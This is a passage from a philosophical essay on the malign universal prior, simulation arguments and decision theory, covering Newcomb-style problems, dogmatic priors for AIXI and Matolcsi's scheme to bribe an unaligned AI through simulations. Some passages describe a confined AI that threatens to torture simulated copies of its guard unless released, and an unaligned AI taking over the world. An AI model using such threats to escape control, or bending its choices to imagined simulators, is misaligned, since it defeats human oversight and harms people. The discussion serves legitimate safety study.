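Both can be right, depending on how the pointer works. If it gives coordinates, specifying any place in a universe takes about the same number of bits, and a trillion simulations together have a trillion times the weight of one. But if the shortest pointer describes the right kind of simulation and then picks out one of the trillion, the second step takes about 40 bits. This reduces the weight of each simulation by a factor of about a trillion and cancels the gain from having more of them. So extra copies don't help a modeller as reliably under the universal prior as they do under Elga's principle.

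### A prior that leaves out the reasoner

Wyeth at first rejected the argument because a program that goes through Adversaria has to describe Adversaria and still pick out one observer in Predictoria. Such a program seemed bound to be longer than one that picks out the observer directly.

He changed his mind because the universal prior doesn't incorporate the fact that somebody is using it. Under the prior, a stream of observations might come from the inside of a star or a random dust cloud, so a program for the real Predictoria needs bits to specify that the observations come from a sensor on a robot or from a brain. Adversaria simulates only decision makers, so a program that picks out one of its simulations has already excluded stars and dust clouds.

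Suppose it takes 200 bits to pick out thinking beings from everything else in Predictoria, and 150 bits to specify the laws and starting conditions of Adversaria, where such beings evolve and fill the universe. If the rest of the pointer is the same length in both cases, the simulation takes 50 fewer bits to specify than the real Predictoria. But people already know that whatever is reasoning about their universe is part of it. A prior that included this knowledge would not count those 200 bits against the real Predictoria, and the simulation would then take 150 more bits to specify.

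Wyeth compares the malign-prior argument to an argument for intelligent design, in which a person reasons that they were unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being created the universe, and they should try to please Him in case He punishes disobedience. Wyeth used to think that an agent using the universal prior would reject this reasoning as too complicated. He now thinks such an agent would take it more seriously than people should, because the prior makes the existence of a thinking observer look like a surprise that needs explaining.

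Experience should gradually weaken the simulation hypothesis, because each time Predictoria passes an important moment without intervention, the hypotheses that predicted an intervention at that moment are wrong. Dai replies that Adversaria can stop each simulation after intervening and start a new one from a point where nothing has happened yet, so there are always simulations that fit what the agent has seen.

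Wyeth answers that the program also has to specify when the intervention happens. Fewer than $2^k$ moments have a description shorter than $k$ bits (fewer than 1,024 for ten bits), so moments with short descriptions eventually become rare, and the agent should learn that it is not in a simulation where somebody intervenes. However, description lengths grow very slowly, so the agent might still fear Adversaria for many years, especially around important decisions.

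### What the simulators would have to achieve

Wyeth lists several conditions that Adversaria would have to meet:

- It has to be simple to describe.
- Intelligent life has to evolve there. If the program had to specify intelligence directly, it would be simpler to use that specification to pick out the agent in Predictoria.
- Life probably has to evolve fairly quickly, because a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits. (Xu is less worried about this, since some very large numbers have short descriptions.)
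- Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing other mathematically possible universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They need a lot of computing power.
- They may have to coordinate with other simulators, who may want something else.

Predictoria has to be computable, and preferably simple, or Adversaria would need to run far more simulations to include it. The agent in Predictoria also has to be able to work out what Adversaria wants.

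The simulators' computing power may be the greatest obstacle. No program can compute the universal prior exactly. Adversaria is a program, so its inhabitants can't compute the prior or simulate an agent that does. They could influence the exact prior, but they couldn't calculate what influence to exert. They can only study agents that use an approximation. A practical approximation has to run in a reasonable time, so it will probably give more weight to programs that run quickly. Adversaria runs very slowly, because it has to simulate a universe for long enough for life to evolve before it can predict anything, so it would have hardly any weight in the approximation.

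Suppose the approximation gives some weight to Adversaria. To see what the agent will predict, the simulators have to simulate the agent's calculations, which include a simulation of Adversaria. Each simulation runs more slowly than the universe that contains it, so the simulators would see their own distant past rather than the choice they are about to make. They would also have to guess which part of their world the program reads as its prediction. Xu suggests they would try the places that are simplest to specify, but no observation would show whether they had guessed correctly.

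The simulators might not need a detailed simulation. An expert adviser can work out what will impress a government without building a copy of it, and the simulators might similarly reason about which agents are likely to exist and how they make predictions. This seems plausible if they only want to spread some general idea, but changing one prediction at the right moment would take much more detailed knowledge.

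Wyeth no longer thinks the malign-prior argument is obviously illogical, but he guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice". Any machine people could build would have to approximate the prior, and the argument may or may not apply to the approximation.

### The Oracle and the alien treaty

*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives a version that doesn't need the universal prior. In its thought experiment, humanity builds a superintelligent Oracle that always tries to make honest predictions. Neighbouring aliens demand territory, and people ask the Oracle how likely the President is to approve of the decision ten years later if humanity goes to war, and how likely if it gives in.

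Ordinary reasoning favours war, because humanity would almost certainly win and the aliens' demands are unjust. But the Oracle reasons that simulating only an Oracle and its observations takes little computation, so there may be millions of simulated Oracles for every real one. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose makers want to influence real Oracles. It also concludes that civilisations with values like the aliens' are probably more common than those with human values. The simulators would therefore reward advice to give in by showing the Oracle a satisfied President, and punish advice to fight by showing it a dissatisfied one. The Oracle predicts that giving in will lead to approval, and humanity hands over the territory.

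The people who follow this advice can disagree with the Oracle about whether they are in a simulation. Matolcsi imagines a farmer on a planet that the aliens now control. The farmer asks why anyone would simulate a poor farmer's life in detail just to influence an Oracle, and concludes that his world is more likely to be real. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but it thinks he is only a sentence in the simulation it is in.

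According to Matolcsi, the main mistake was asking the Oracle for a probability instead of an expected value. Suppose there are a million simulated Oracles for every real one, and a real Oracle's advice decides the fate of a billion planets while a simulated Oracle's advice affects only one. The Oracle has about a one-in-a-million chance of being real, but that chance contributes about 1,000 planets to the expected effect of its advice, while the near certainty of being simulated contributes about one. The Oracle should therefore advise humanity as if it were real.

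He applies this to himself. He thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a short simulation and will see a message in the sky thanking him for his work. But he wouldn't bet a friend $100 on it, because the money would be worthless if he was about to disappear.

This is a good answer for someone who cares about the world as a whole, but it relies on multiplying a small probability by an enormous stake, just as the mugger does. An agent that ignored probabilities below one in 100,000 would ignore the possibility that it is real and do what the simulators want. An agent with a low enough ceiling on utility would do the same, because a billion planets would count for little more than one. The simulators could also raise the stakes by promising rewards in their own universe. Matolcsi acknowledges this, but thinks it reasonable to assume that decisions in unsimulated worlds matter more overall.

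This argument does not work for Dr. Evil. He cares about whether the PDF will torture him, and that danger is no smaller because the original's decision matters to everyone else. Matolcsi says he has no really good answer for selfish people, and suggests that caring selfishly about one copy and not the others may be incoherent.

### Refusing the simulators

Dr. Evil might do better by choosing a policy before the message arrives. He knows then that he is the original, and he doesn't care about any duplicates, so he would like to bind himself to refuse. If the PDF predicts he will refuse, it has no reason to make Dup. The same reasoning protects a victim from a blackmailer who predicts his response.

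If the PDF makes Dup anyway, it will torture someone who remembers adopting the policy and believing it would do him no harm. Dr. Evil has to be willing to keep to the policy even though he may be that person.

The same policy might work for someone guarding an AI confined to a computer. The AI says that it has already simulated a million copies of the guard, and that it will torture them unless he lets it out. If he would respond by switching it off at once, an AI that knows him well enough to copy him also knows that the threat won't work. It could instead simulate people who resemble him but would give in. That shouldn't make him think he is one of them, but the AI would still be threatening to hurt a great many people.

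In the discussion under Wyeth's essay, one participant applies this reasoning to the universal prior. A simulator will reproduce an agent's observations only if it expects to gain influence over the agent. If the agent ignores simulators when it makes decisions, they gain nothing by simulating it, so they won't. The agent should then assign zero probability to being in such a simulation, and its prior is no longer malign. On this view, the problem comes from combining the universal prior with a bad decision theory, and an agent with a better decision theory would be safe.

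Another participant answers that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and those beliefs come from its prior. If the prior is malign, the agent's model of the world starts to predict that most of the available actions will have terrible results, and the agent doesn't experience this as a threat from somebody. It can't decide to ignore its beliefs because they are malign, since that would be another belief.

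The defender of refusal replies that an agent's model of the world includes a rough model of itself, and that this self-model affects what the agent believes about its situation. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent that knows it will take only the closed box should think it very unlikely that the predictor expected it to take both. Similarly, an agent that knows it ignores simulators should think it unlikely that anyone is simulating it to influence it.

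The reply works for an agent that can recognise a hypothesis about simulators and trace its probability to what they would gain, but not for one whose black-box model produces only predictions. Matolcsi's Oracle could in principle reason about how simulators would respond to its rule, but the President is told only that giving in will lead to approval, so he has no way to do the same.

The probability of being a copy may also not fall to zero. If running the copies uses one planet's worth of resources and success gains the simulator a billion planets, the attempt is worthwhile whenever the agent has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of complying. An agent that almost always refuses would still be worth copying, unless the simulator could be nearly certain that it would refuse.

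Merely avoiding deals with distant beings doesn't help. Another commenter points out that an agent who follows causal decision theory will still obey if it thinks that 99.9 per cent of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience. Such an agent may assign too much probability to the simulations, though it does not overvalue the simulators' offer.

The agent could correct that mistake once it saw that the simulators' promises were false. But by then it might have done something irreversible, such as handing over all its power in return for a reward. Threats can stay credible for longer than promises, because an agent that always obeys never finds out whether anyone would have carried them out.

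*Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an article on the AI alignment pages of the website Arbital, considers a case in which the agent is right to think it may be a copy. A distant superintelligence runs so many copies of an AI that the AI's best explanation of its experiences is that it is one of them. The superintelligence can then influence what the AI believes about the causes of those experiences, including who its programmers are and what they want. It will do this only if its aims depend on what happens where the original AI is and the AI's goals depend on such beliefs.

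Christiano replies in the comments that an AI should learn from its mistakes. If it has expected a hundred times to find itself in a simulation and has been wrong each time, it should stop expecting it. He considers it a failure of learning to start by giving every indistinguishable observer the same probability. One response is that the superintelligence may actually have made a million copies. Almost every AI that believes it is a copy would then be right, so a method that removes only false beliefs won't protect the original.

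Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends designing the first advanced AIs so that they don't think about distant superintelligences at all. An AI that never considers what a distant simulator wants has no reason to obey it. But the AI would also have to avoid ordinary scientific questions, such as why people have seen no signs of alien life. Christiano thinks it is futile to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering possibilities that people can think of.

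## Whether any way of deciding is safe from a modeller that rewards mistakes

An agent can defend itself against a hostile simulator that wants something from it by thinking clearly about what the simulator sees and stands to gain. This defence fails against a modeller that rewards agents for thinking badly, because a careful reasoner then does worse than a careless one. No way of deciding does well under every modeller, and the proof takes only a few lines. It is harder to say what this means for an actual choice.

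### Newcomb's problem and the rich one-boxers

The debate about rewarded irrationality began with Newcomb's problem, which Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers. The closed box holds a million dollars only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the thousand in the open one. Let $p$ be the chance that she is right, whichever he does. Taking one box brings in more on average when

$$10^6\,p > 10^6\,(1-p) + 10^3,$$

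which holds for any $p$ above 0.5005. A predictor who is barely better than a coin therefore makes one-boxers richer on average than two-boxers, even though she fills the boxes before anyone chooses.

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, defended taking both boxes. They concluded that if someone predicts behaviour very well and pays richly for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), gave the same answer to one-boxers who taunted him about their millions. He argued that two-boxers never turned down a million dollars, because no million was available to them when they chose.

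*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* quotes the causal decision theorist James Joyce, who imagines a conversation between a two-boxer, Rachel, and a one-boxer, Irene. Rachel admits she would like to be Irene's type, since the psychologist who makes the predictions would then have given her a million. She still thinks each of them should take the extra thousand. Yudkowsky replies in the post that one can sensibly envy someone's genes, but if Rachel envies only Irene's choice, she should make that choice herself.

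Two-boxers can also ask some of their critics why they aren't rich. In *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer Chloe reminds the one-boxer Erica of a game in which both boxes were transparent. An evidential decision theorist who can see the money takes both boxes, so in that game she too ends up poorer than people who would have left the thousand behind. A functional decision theorist takes one box even when she can see that both are full, so the taunt doesn't apply to her, though Yudkowsky and Soares accept that her choice looks odd.

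### Rewards that the agent knows about

Lewis went on to ask whether one-boxers have to accept Gibbard and Harper's moral for their own idea of rationality. He decided, with regret, that they don't. Suppose the predictor announces that from now on he will leave the million only when he expects the choice that evidential decision theory calls irrational. Let $a$ be the agent's credence that the million is there if he takes one box, and $b$ his credence that it is there if he takes both. By evidential standards, taking one box is better exactly when $a > b + 0.001$. Each possibility then contradicts itself:

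- If taking one box is irrational, the predictor leaves the million for people he expects to take one box. That makes $a$ close to 1 and $b$ close to 0, so taking one box is rational.
- If taking both is irrational, $a$ is close to 0 and $b$ is close to 1, so taking both is rational.
- If the two choices tie, the predictor never leaves the million, and $a$ and $b$ are both close to 0. Taking both is then better by a thousand dollars, so they don't tie.

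The predictor can make an act rational for anyone who treats acts as evidence by announcing a large enough reward for it. So he can reward people for acting irrationally by evidential standards only if the reward is a surprise. Someone suggested to Lewis that an agent might be certain he will do the rational thing, conclude that the million isn't there, and rationally take both boxes. Lewis answered that a person who is already certain what he will do is no longer deliberating.

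This protects an agent only if the reward depends on his act. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon who scans people's brains and tortures everyone whose rational capacities exceed some minimum. It also mentions a reward for each time someone honestly believes the conclusion of a fallacious argument. Even if an agent knows all about these schemes, no choice he makes by reasoning well will spare him the torture or earn him the reward.

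### Schelling's robber

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a case in which irrationality is useful even without a supernatural predictor. A robber breaks into a man's house while the police are at least fifteen minutes away. He threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe within five minutes. If the man opens it, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car. If the man refuses, the robber may shoot a child to show that he is serious.

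The man remembers a book on conflict by the economist Thomas Schelling, and takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. "Go ahead," he tells the robber. "I love my children. So please kill them." When the robber tortures him, the man complains of agony and asks for more. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber can only leave. The robber also has less reason to kill him, because the man is in no state to write down the number of the robber's car.

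Parfit calls this rational irrationality, because it was rational for the man to take a drug that makes him act irrationally. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed that the man's acts under the drug are irrational. He held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is good for the agent to have, and he pointed out that the man's crazy behaviour is what convinces the robber.

*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) changes the story to meet this objection. The robber now sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so he needs no further convincing. The man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. These acts help nobody, but they result from the drugged state that is saving the family. Gauthier's view implies that the man is acting rationally, which is very hard to believe.

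The same distinction applies to beliefs. An offer of a million dollars for believing that 7 + 5 = 13 is a reason to want the belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true. Most people also can't adopt a belief just because they would be paid for it. Parfit imagines learning that he is fatally ill and hiring a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy. The hypnotist would also have to make him forget the arrangement, because he would lose the belief if he remembered how he got it. Similarly, an agent that wants to be rewarded for sincere mistakes has to make itself confused and then forget why it did so.

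A useful disposition can also become dangerous. In another of Parfit's cases, two men on a desert island can read each other's intentions, and one keeps threatening to blow them both up to make the other his slave. The second man turns himself into someone who ignores threats, reasonably expecting this to keep him free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. Parfit thinks ignoring this threat would be irrational, however sensible it was to become someone who ignores threats. A functional decision theorist would ignore it if such lapses were rare enough, so she and Parfit disagree about whether a good policy can justify a fatal act.

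### A modeller for every procedure

Let $D$ be any computable way of deciding. It is a program that takes the description of a choice and always returns one of the options. A modeller can defeat it as follows:

1. The modeller writes a description $s$ of a choice between a left-hand and a right-hand box.
2. It runs $D$ on $s$.
3. It puts a million dollars in the box that $D$ did not choose, and nothing in the other.

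An agent that uses $D$ gets nothing, while an agent that takes the other box gets a million. So one of two crude rules, "always take the left box" or "always take the right box", does better than $D$. The proof works for any $D$ that is computable and always gives an answer, so every such procedure does worse than one of its rivals against some modeller.

Telling the agent about the trick doesn't help. The description $s$ can include the modeller's whole rule, since a program can contain a description of itself. The agent may start to favour the left box, realise that the money must then be on the right, and switch. But the modeller has run that reasoning too, including every switch, so whichever box the agent finally takes is empty.

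Real randomness gives some protection. If the agent chooses between two boxes by tossing a coin that nobody can predict, the modeller can do no better than put the money in the box the agent is less likely to choose. If the coin is fair, the agent gets the money half the time. With 100 boxes and the money in the least likely one, the agent's chance is at most 1 per cent.

Not every theory recommends the coin, as Yudkowsky and Soares show with the problem of Death in Damascus. Death predicts perfectly which city a person will be in tomorrow and waits for her there. She can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and she values survival at $1 million. If she is a causal decision theorist, she wants to switch cities whenever she expects to settle on one. Yet she turns down a coin that Death can't predict, even for a dollar. She knows that Death will meet her wherever she decides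 to go, but she calculates as if his location were independent of her decision, so she thinks she already has at least an even chance of escape. A functional decision theorist expects to die in either city, so she stays in Damascus and keeps the $1,000.

An agent too complicated for any modeller to run might seem safe. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is such an agent, because no computer can run it. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights them by a universal prior, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and later ones count for less.

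Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI is no safer than the other ways of deciding. AIXI takes some particular first action, even if nobody can compute which. So there is a simple environment in which that action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 for ever. The action is written into the environment's program, so the environment doesn't have to predict anything. If an examiner gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight when scoring agents, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

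Leike and Hutter prove a more general result about Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, which seemed to recommend it, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy has it. Given any policy and any challenger that does better somewhere, they find a history after which the two act differently. They construct an environment that produces this history and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the policy's action, and 0 forever if it takes any other. The challenger does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment. Even a policy of doing nothing is Pareto optimal, because some possible environment rewards doing nothing.

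### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that when a mind reader punishes people for using a particular decision procedure, "no decision theory is safe". They therefore compare theories only on what they call fair problems. A problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. A predictor in a fair problem may respond to what she expects the agent to do, but not to the agent's reasoning or to what the agent would do in another problem.

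Choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet is a hopeless rule in general, but it does well if a predictor rewards exactly the agents that follow it. That problem is unfair, because someone who picks the same option for a better reason gets nothing. Newcomb's problem is fair, because the predictor pays anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. If she instead scanned people's brains and punished those who believed in causal decision theory, functional decision theorists would agree that those people were being treated unfairly.

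Anyone who says that a problem rewards irrationality also needs independent grounds for calling the successful rule irrational. Given such grounds, the charge may explain why the rule succeeds in one odd case. Alphabetical choice, for example, gives bad answers in most other problems. Against evidential decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares cite an imaginary world in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist gives up smoking there and is no healthier for it. But critics can't dismiss a new theory's success in Newcomb's problem this way without first showing that the theory is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

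An obvious objection is that the condition excludes the awkward cases by definition. If functional decision theorists may set aside any problem in which someone punishes their way of thinking, their theory's success on the remaining problems means less. Unfair problems also arise outside stories about demons, because people often judge others by how they reason. For example, a woman choosing a business partner might turn down a man who keeps his promises only because he has calculated that doing so benefits him, even though she expects him to keep every one.

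*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* contains an exchange about a government that tortures everyone who believes in functional decision theory. The critic says that believers would be worse off, and the reply is that one can invent such a government for any theory, so the example doesn't count against any one of them. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* also appeals to symmetry, and says that people who object to the idea of fair problems would never hold another method of deciding to this standard. The symmetry argument is a good answer to someone who thinks the government refutes the theory, but it gives no reason to expect that the modellers an agent actually meets will be fair.

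The condition is also hard to state. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game in which someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their functional decision theorist, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may win. Yet the punishment depends only on what a player does, so the game seems to satisfy their definition. The modeller with two boxes also satisfies it, because it pays whoever takes the right box, however they reason. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be fairer to compare Fiona's result with a causal decision theorist's result when the copy is of him, but they don't know how to turn this into a general rule.

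Another borderline case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can work out what the predictor has done and is then tempted to take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without simulating the agent in full, so the agent loses the million because of its extra power. In the discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem?*, one participant defines three basically equivalent classes of fair problem, none of which includes this case. He has not found such a class for ordinary programs. Another participant replies that other formal notions of fairness do include the case.

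The claim that functional decision theory wins every fair problem is still a conjecture, and nobody has managed to define which problems are fair. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it loses to a rival. Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he thinks the theory is wrong.

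### An agent afraid of hell

The modeller with two boxes is outside the agent, but Leike and Hutter also show what happens when an agent's own prior gives most of its weight to a modeller. They call this the dogmatic prior because it makes AIXI conform to any "dogmatic ideology" they choose.

Let $\pi$ be the policy they want AIXI to follow, and let $\xi$ be the mixture of all computable environments under an ordinary universal prior. They define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first departure. This environment is a modeller in the full sense, since it has to run $\pi$ at every step to check whether the agent has obeyed. The dogmatic prior combines the two:

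$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations, so its credence stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ in $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ in $\xi$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, it remains about 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell. Even if disobedience would bring the maximum reward under $\xi$, the agent expects at most about 0.0099 from it, so obeying is better whenever the agent expects more than 0.01 from $\pi$.

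It would be too strong to say that such an agent never leaves the policy. The theorem has several conditions:

- The policy has to be computable, or no computable environment could check for departures.
- The agent must have followed the policy up to now.
- The expected future reward from continuing, calculated with the ordinary mixture $\xi$, must be greater than $\varepsilon$.

If the expected reward under the policy falls below $\varepsilon$, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may risk hell because it has little reward left to lose. The result is unconditional only for an agent with a finite lifetime. Such an agent has finitely many possible histories, and the expected reward after each is above zero, so $\varepsilon$ can be set below all of these values. For any policy, some universal prior therefore makes it the only optimal one until the agent's lifetime ends.

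The policy can be poor. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. A dogmatic prior keeps AIXI's average reward at one third, while random guessing would earn one half. But AIXI learns to predict the sequence if it cares only about the next reward, because later punishments don't affect its choice.

Two of the usual defences against Pascal's mugger fail here. Capping utility changes nothing, because no reward is above 1 already. Ignoring small probabilities makes matters worse. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, the agent ignores the possibility that it is in the ordinary world and becomes certain that disobedience leads to hell.

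The result also shows that the choice of programming language can matter more for acting than for predicting. Replacing one universal programming language with another adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, so a predictor that starts with a strange language makes only a limited number of extra mistakes. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the language behind the dogmatic prior adds only about seven bits to ordinary programs. This would barely affect a predictor, but an agent may behave differently for ever, because it never takes the action that would show the threat to be empty.

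Leike and Hutter regard the languages behind such priors as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The result also holds with many hellish environments instead of one. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives each environment a twin that behaves identically until the agent departs from the policy, then sends the agent to hell. It puts much more weight on the twin than on the original.

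Exploring would help the agent discover empty threats. An agent called BayesExp explores enough that, averaged over time, its results approach the best possible from wherever it has ended up. To achieve this, it has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If one of them leads to hell, a state where nothing the agent does can improve its rewards, it still counts as successful because it is doing as well as it can from there.

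### When the possibility should count

The theorem shows that some prior makes an agent cling to a given policy out of fear, but not that a reasonable prior would. An agent that starts out 99 per cent sure that departing from the policy leads to hell has been given the conclusion in advance, and the same construction would work just as well for the opposite policy.

A person may worry that she ought to reason badly in case something is modelling her and rewards it. As with opposite muggers, her choice depends on whether a modeller that rewards bad reasoning is more probable than one that rewards good reasoning equally. The proofs show that both kinds of modeller are possible, which at most makes both probabilities greater than zero, but they don't show which is larger. Someone who acts on the possibility of Yudkowsky's Professor God, who rewards mistaken atheists, needs a reason to think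 him more probable than a god who rewards the opposite.

In Yudkowsky's telling of Newcomb's problem, the agent has evidence that taking one box is rewarded: the predictor has been right on all 100 observed occasions, and everyone who took one box found a million dollars in it. Parfit's victim has a robber in his house who responds to threats and incentives in familiar ways, and the drug he takes soon wears off. A person who makes herself permanently confused for the sake of an unseen modeller has no comparable evidence, and her confusion will make her less able to recognise such evidence if it appears later.

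## Whether the demands of possible modellers cancel out

For every being that would simulate an agent and reward an act, there could be another that would reward the opposite act. An agent that suspects it is being modelled, but can't tell which kind of modeller is more common, may decide that their demands cancel out and go back to its ordinary reasons.

The calculation is the same as for opposite muggers, but cancellation is easier with modellers because they needn't promise vast rewards. Suppose the agent assigns probability $p$ to being a copy run by someone who rewards an act, and $q$ to being a copy run by someone who gives the same reward for refusing. If the reward is ten times what the agent loses by acting, the agent should refuse unless $p$ exceeds $q$ by more than a tenth, so $p$ and $q$ need only roughly match for the demands to cancel.

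Dr. Evil could benefit if opposing threats roughly matched. Suppose a second organisation, as truthful as the PDF, tells him that it has also made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate if it surrenders. By Elga's principle, he is equally likely to be the original or either duplicate, so the threats cancel and he can go ahead with his plans. But if the PDF then makes another duplicate, he has two chances in four of being its prisoner and one in four of being its rival's. If he minds torture more than losing his plans, he should then go back to surrendering. The balance between modellers depends on how many copies each decides to make, and they can change that number.

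### Competition among simulators

Christiano encountered a version of the cancellation argument in a discussion of the universal prior. A critic said that simulators in other universes might prefer to use their computing power for something else, because they would be competing with many others with opposing values and so would gain very little influence over our beliefs.

Christiano replied that the prior would still be malign. If hardly anyone manipulates it, a simulator who tries will gain a lot of influence, so others will try too. If so many manipulate it that there is little influence left to gain, the critic has already conceded that the prior is malign. Christiano agreed that competition limits manipulation, but argued that simulators would stop joining in only when manipulators already had a large majority of the probability.

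A simple model shows what this conclusion depends on. Let the honest programs have a total weight of 1 and the manipulators a total weight of $M$. Suppose that full control of a prediction is worth $V$ to any simulator, that each unit of weight costs $k$, and that each unit brings a share $1/(1+M)$ of the control. Joining in pays as long as

$$\frac{V}{1+M} > k.$$

Simulators therefore stop when $M = V/k - 1$, and by then manipulators have a share of $1 - k/V$ of the total weight. Their share is 99 per cent if control is worth 100 times the resources needed to gain a unit of weight, but only 20 per cent if it is worth 1.25 times those resources. Christiano's position depends on influence taking few resources, which the original argument for a malign prior is meant to establish.

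His reply counts against the claim that competition keeps simulators away, but it leaves open which way they would push predictions. Even if they are evenly divided, they can still change the decisions of an agent that relies on the prior for predictions. Suppose manipulators have 99 per cent of the weight, and half of them predict that a bridge will hold while half predict that it will collapse. The honest programs are 99 per cent sure it will hold, but the combined prediction gives it only about a 50 per cent chance. Someone who crosses bridges only when she is 95 per cent sure they will hold will not cross, which is the outcome one group of manipulators wants.

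Wei Dai replied to the cancellation argument while discussing Predictoria, whose inhabitants may be in simulations run by Adversaria. He argued that if the simulations together far outweigh the real Predictoria, as he assumed, the inhabitants should expect constant departures from normal physics, perhaps in many directions because different simulators want different things. He said the inhabitants would have a strong motive to study how those interventions are distributed, and should not just assume that they cancel out.

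Dai claims only that it would be worth finding out whether the distribution is lopsided. Suppose an agent knows that 60 per cent of its simulators want one act and 40 per cent want the opposite, but not which act has the majority. Each simulator rewards obedience with 1,000 units. Before the agent investigates, either act has an expected value of 500 units. Once it knows which act is more popular, it can expect 600 from choosing that one. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 100 units to find out, even though the demands cancel exactly on its present evidence. This assumes that there is something to find and that the agent wants to obey the majority, since an agent with a policy of ignoring simulators has no use for the information.

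### Bargains and common demands

Modellers with opposed aims have a reason to compromise. Suppose one offers an agent ten planets for making paperclips and another offers ten for making corkscrews instead. If the two are equally likely, the offers cancel and neither modeller gains anything. They would do better if both asked the agent to make half of each, because the agent would then face a single demand with no opposing demand to cancel it.

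Christiano expected simulators to reach agreements of this kind and to use their influence over the prior to serve some compromise between their values, though he acknowledged this was a minority view. But simulators in separate universes can't talk to each other, so each has to work out who the others are, what they want and what terms they would accept, and trust them to reason the same way.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) says he thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning whatever beings have the dominant preferences and agreements at the largest scale of existence. They might be advanced civilisations, simulators, superintelligent machines or gods. He allows that they may be in conflict, indifferent to one another or completely united.

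They could unite because similar conditions gave them similar preferences. Members who meet could develop norms as human societies do, and members who never meet could model one another and base their choices on what they expect the others to do. Bostrom adds that even enemies may want the same norm. For example, two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

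Opposed demands can cancel while a shared one remains. Suppose half of the modellers give ten planets for an act, half give ten for its opposite, and all of them give two for keeping agreements. The ten-planet rewards cancel, and the agent still has a reason to keep agreements.

Bostrom tries to infer what the host might want from humanity. He suggests that it would care more about how cooperative a new superintelligence is than about its goals. He also thinks that, other things being equal, the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely that humanity never builds superintelligence.

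Some of his other inferences depend on facts that nobody knows. Human values are fairly easy to satisfy, since people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of 100. A host might therefore prefer a machine with human values to one that always wants more resources. But suppose most members of the host are machines whose makers failed to give them the intended goals. If such failures nearly always produce the same goal, the host may want humanity to fail too, because that would add another machine with that goal. If the failures produce competing goals, the host may want humanity to succeed.

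The inference that modellers prefer cooperation seems the safest of these, because almost any modeller would rather deal with agents that keep bargains. But it is the least useful to an agent in the middle of a dispute. An agent that wants to cooperate still has to decide with whom, and it can't satisfy two modellers who want opposite things.

### Ten planets for one

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a scheme that depends on the balance between simulators. In the scheme, humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its aims, spreads through space, and uses a small part of its resources to simulate societies about to build advanced AI. In some of these simulations, an AI with other goals takes over the world. The simulators make the simulation convincing enough that the AI can't yet tell whether its world is real.

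The simulators then watch what the AI does. They want it to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, and to change its own code so that it will never harm humans and will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or starts testing whether its world is simulated before changing its code, they stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

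An AI that takes over the real Earth will not know whether it is in one of these simulations. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible and so values every planet equally. By sparing humanity, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if the friendly simulators are running that world. If $p$ is the probability that they are, and there are no other simulators, it should spare humanity when $10p > 1-p$, or $p > 1/11$.

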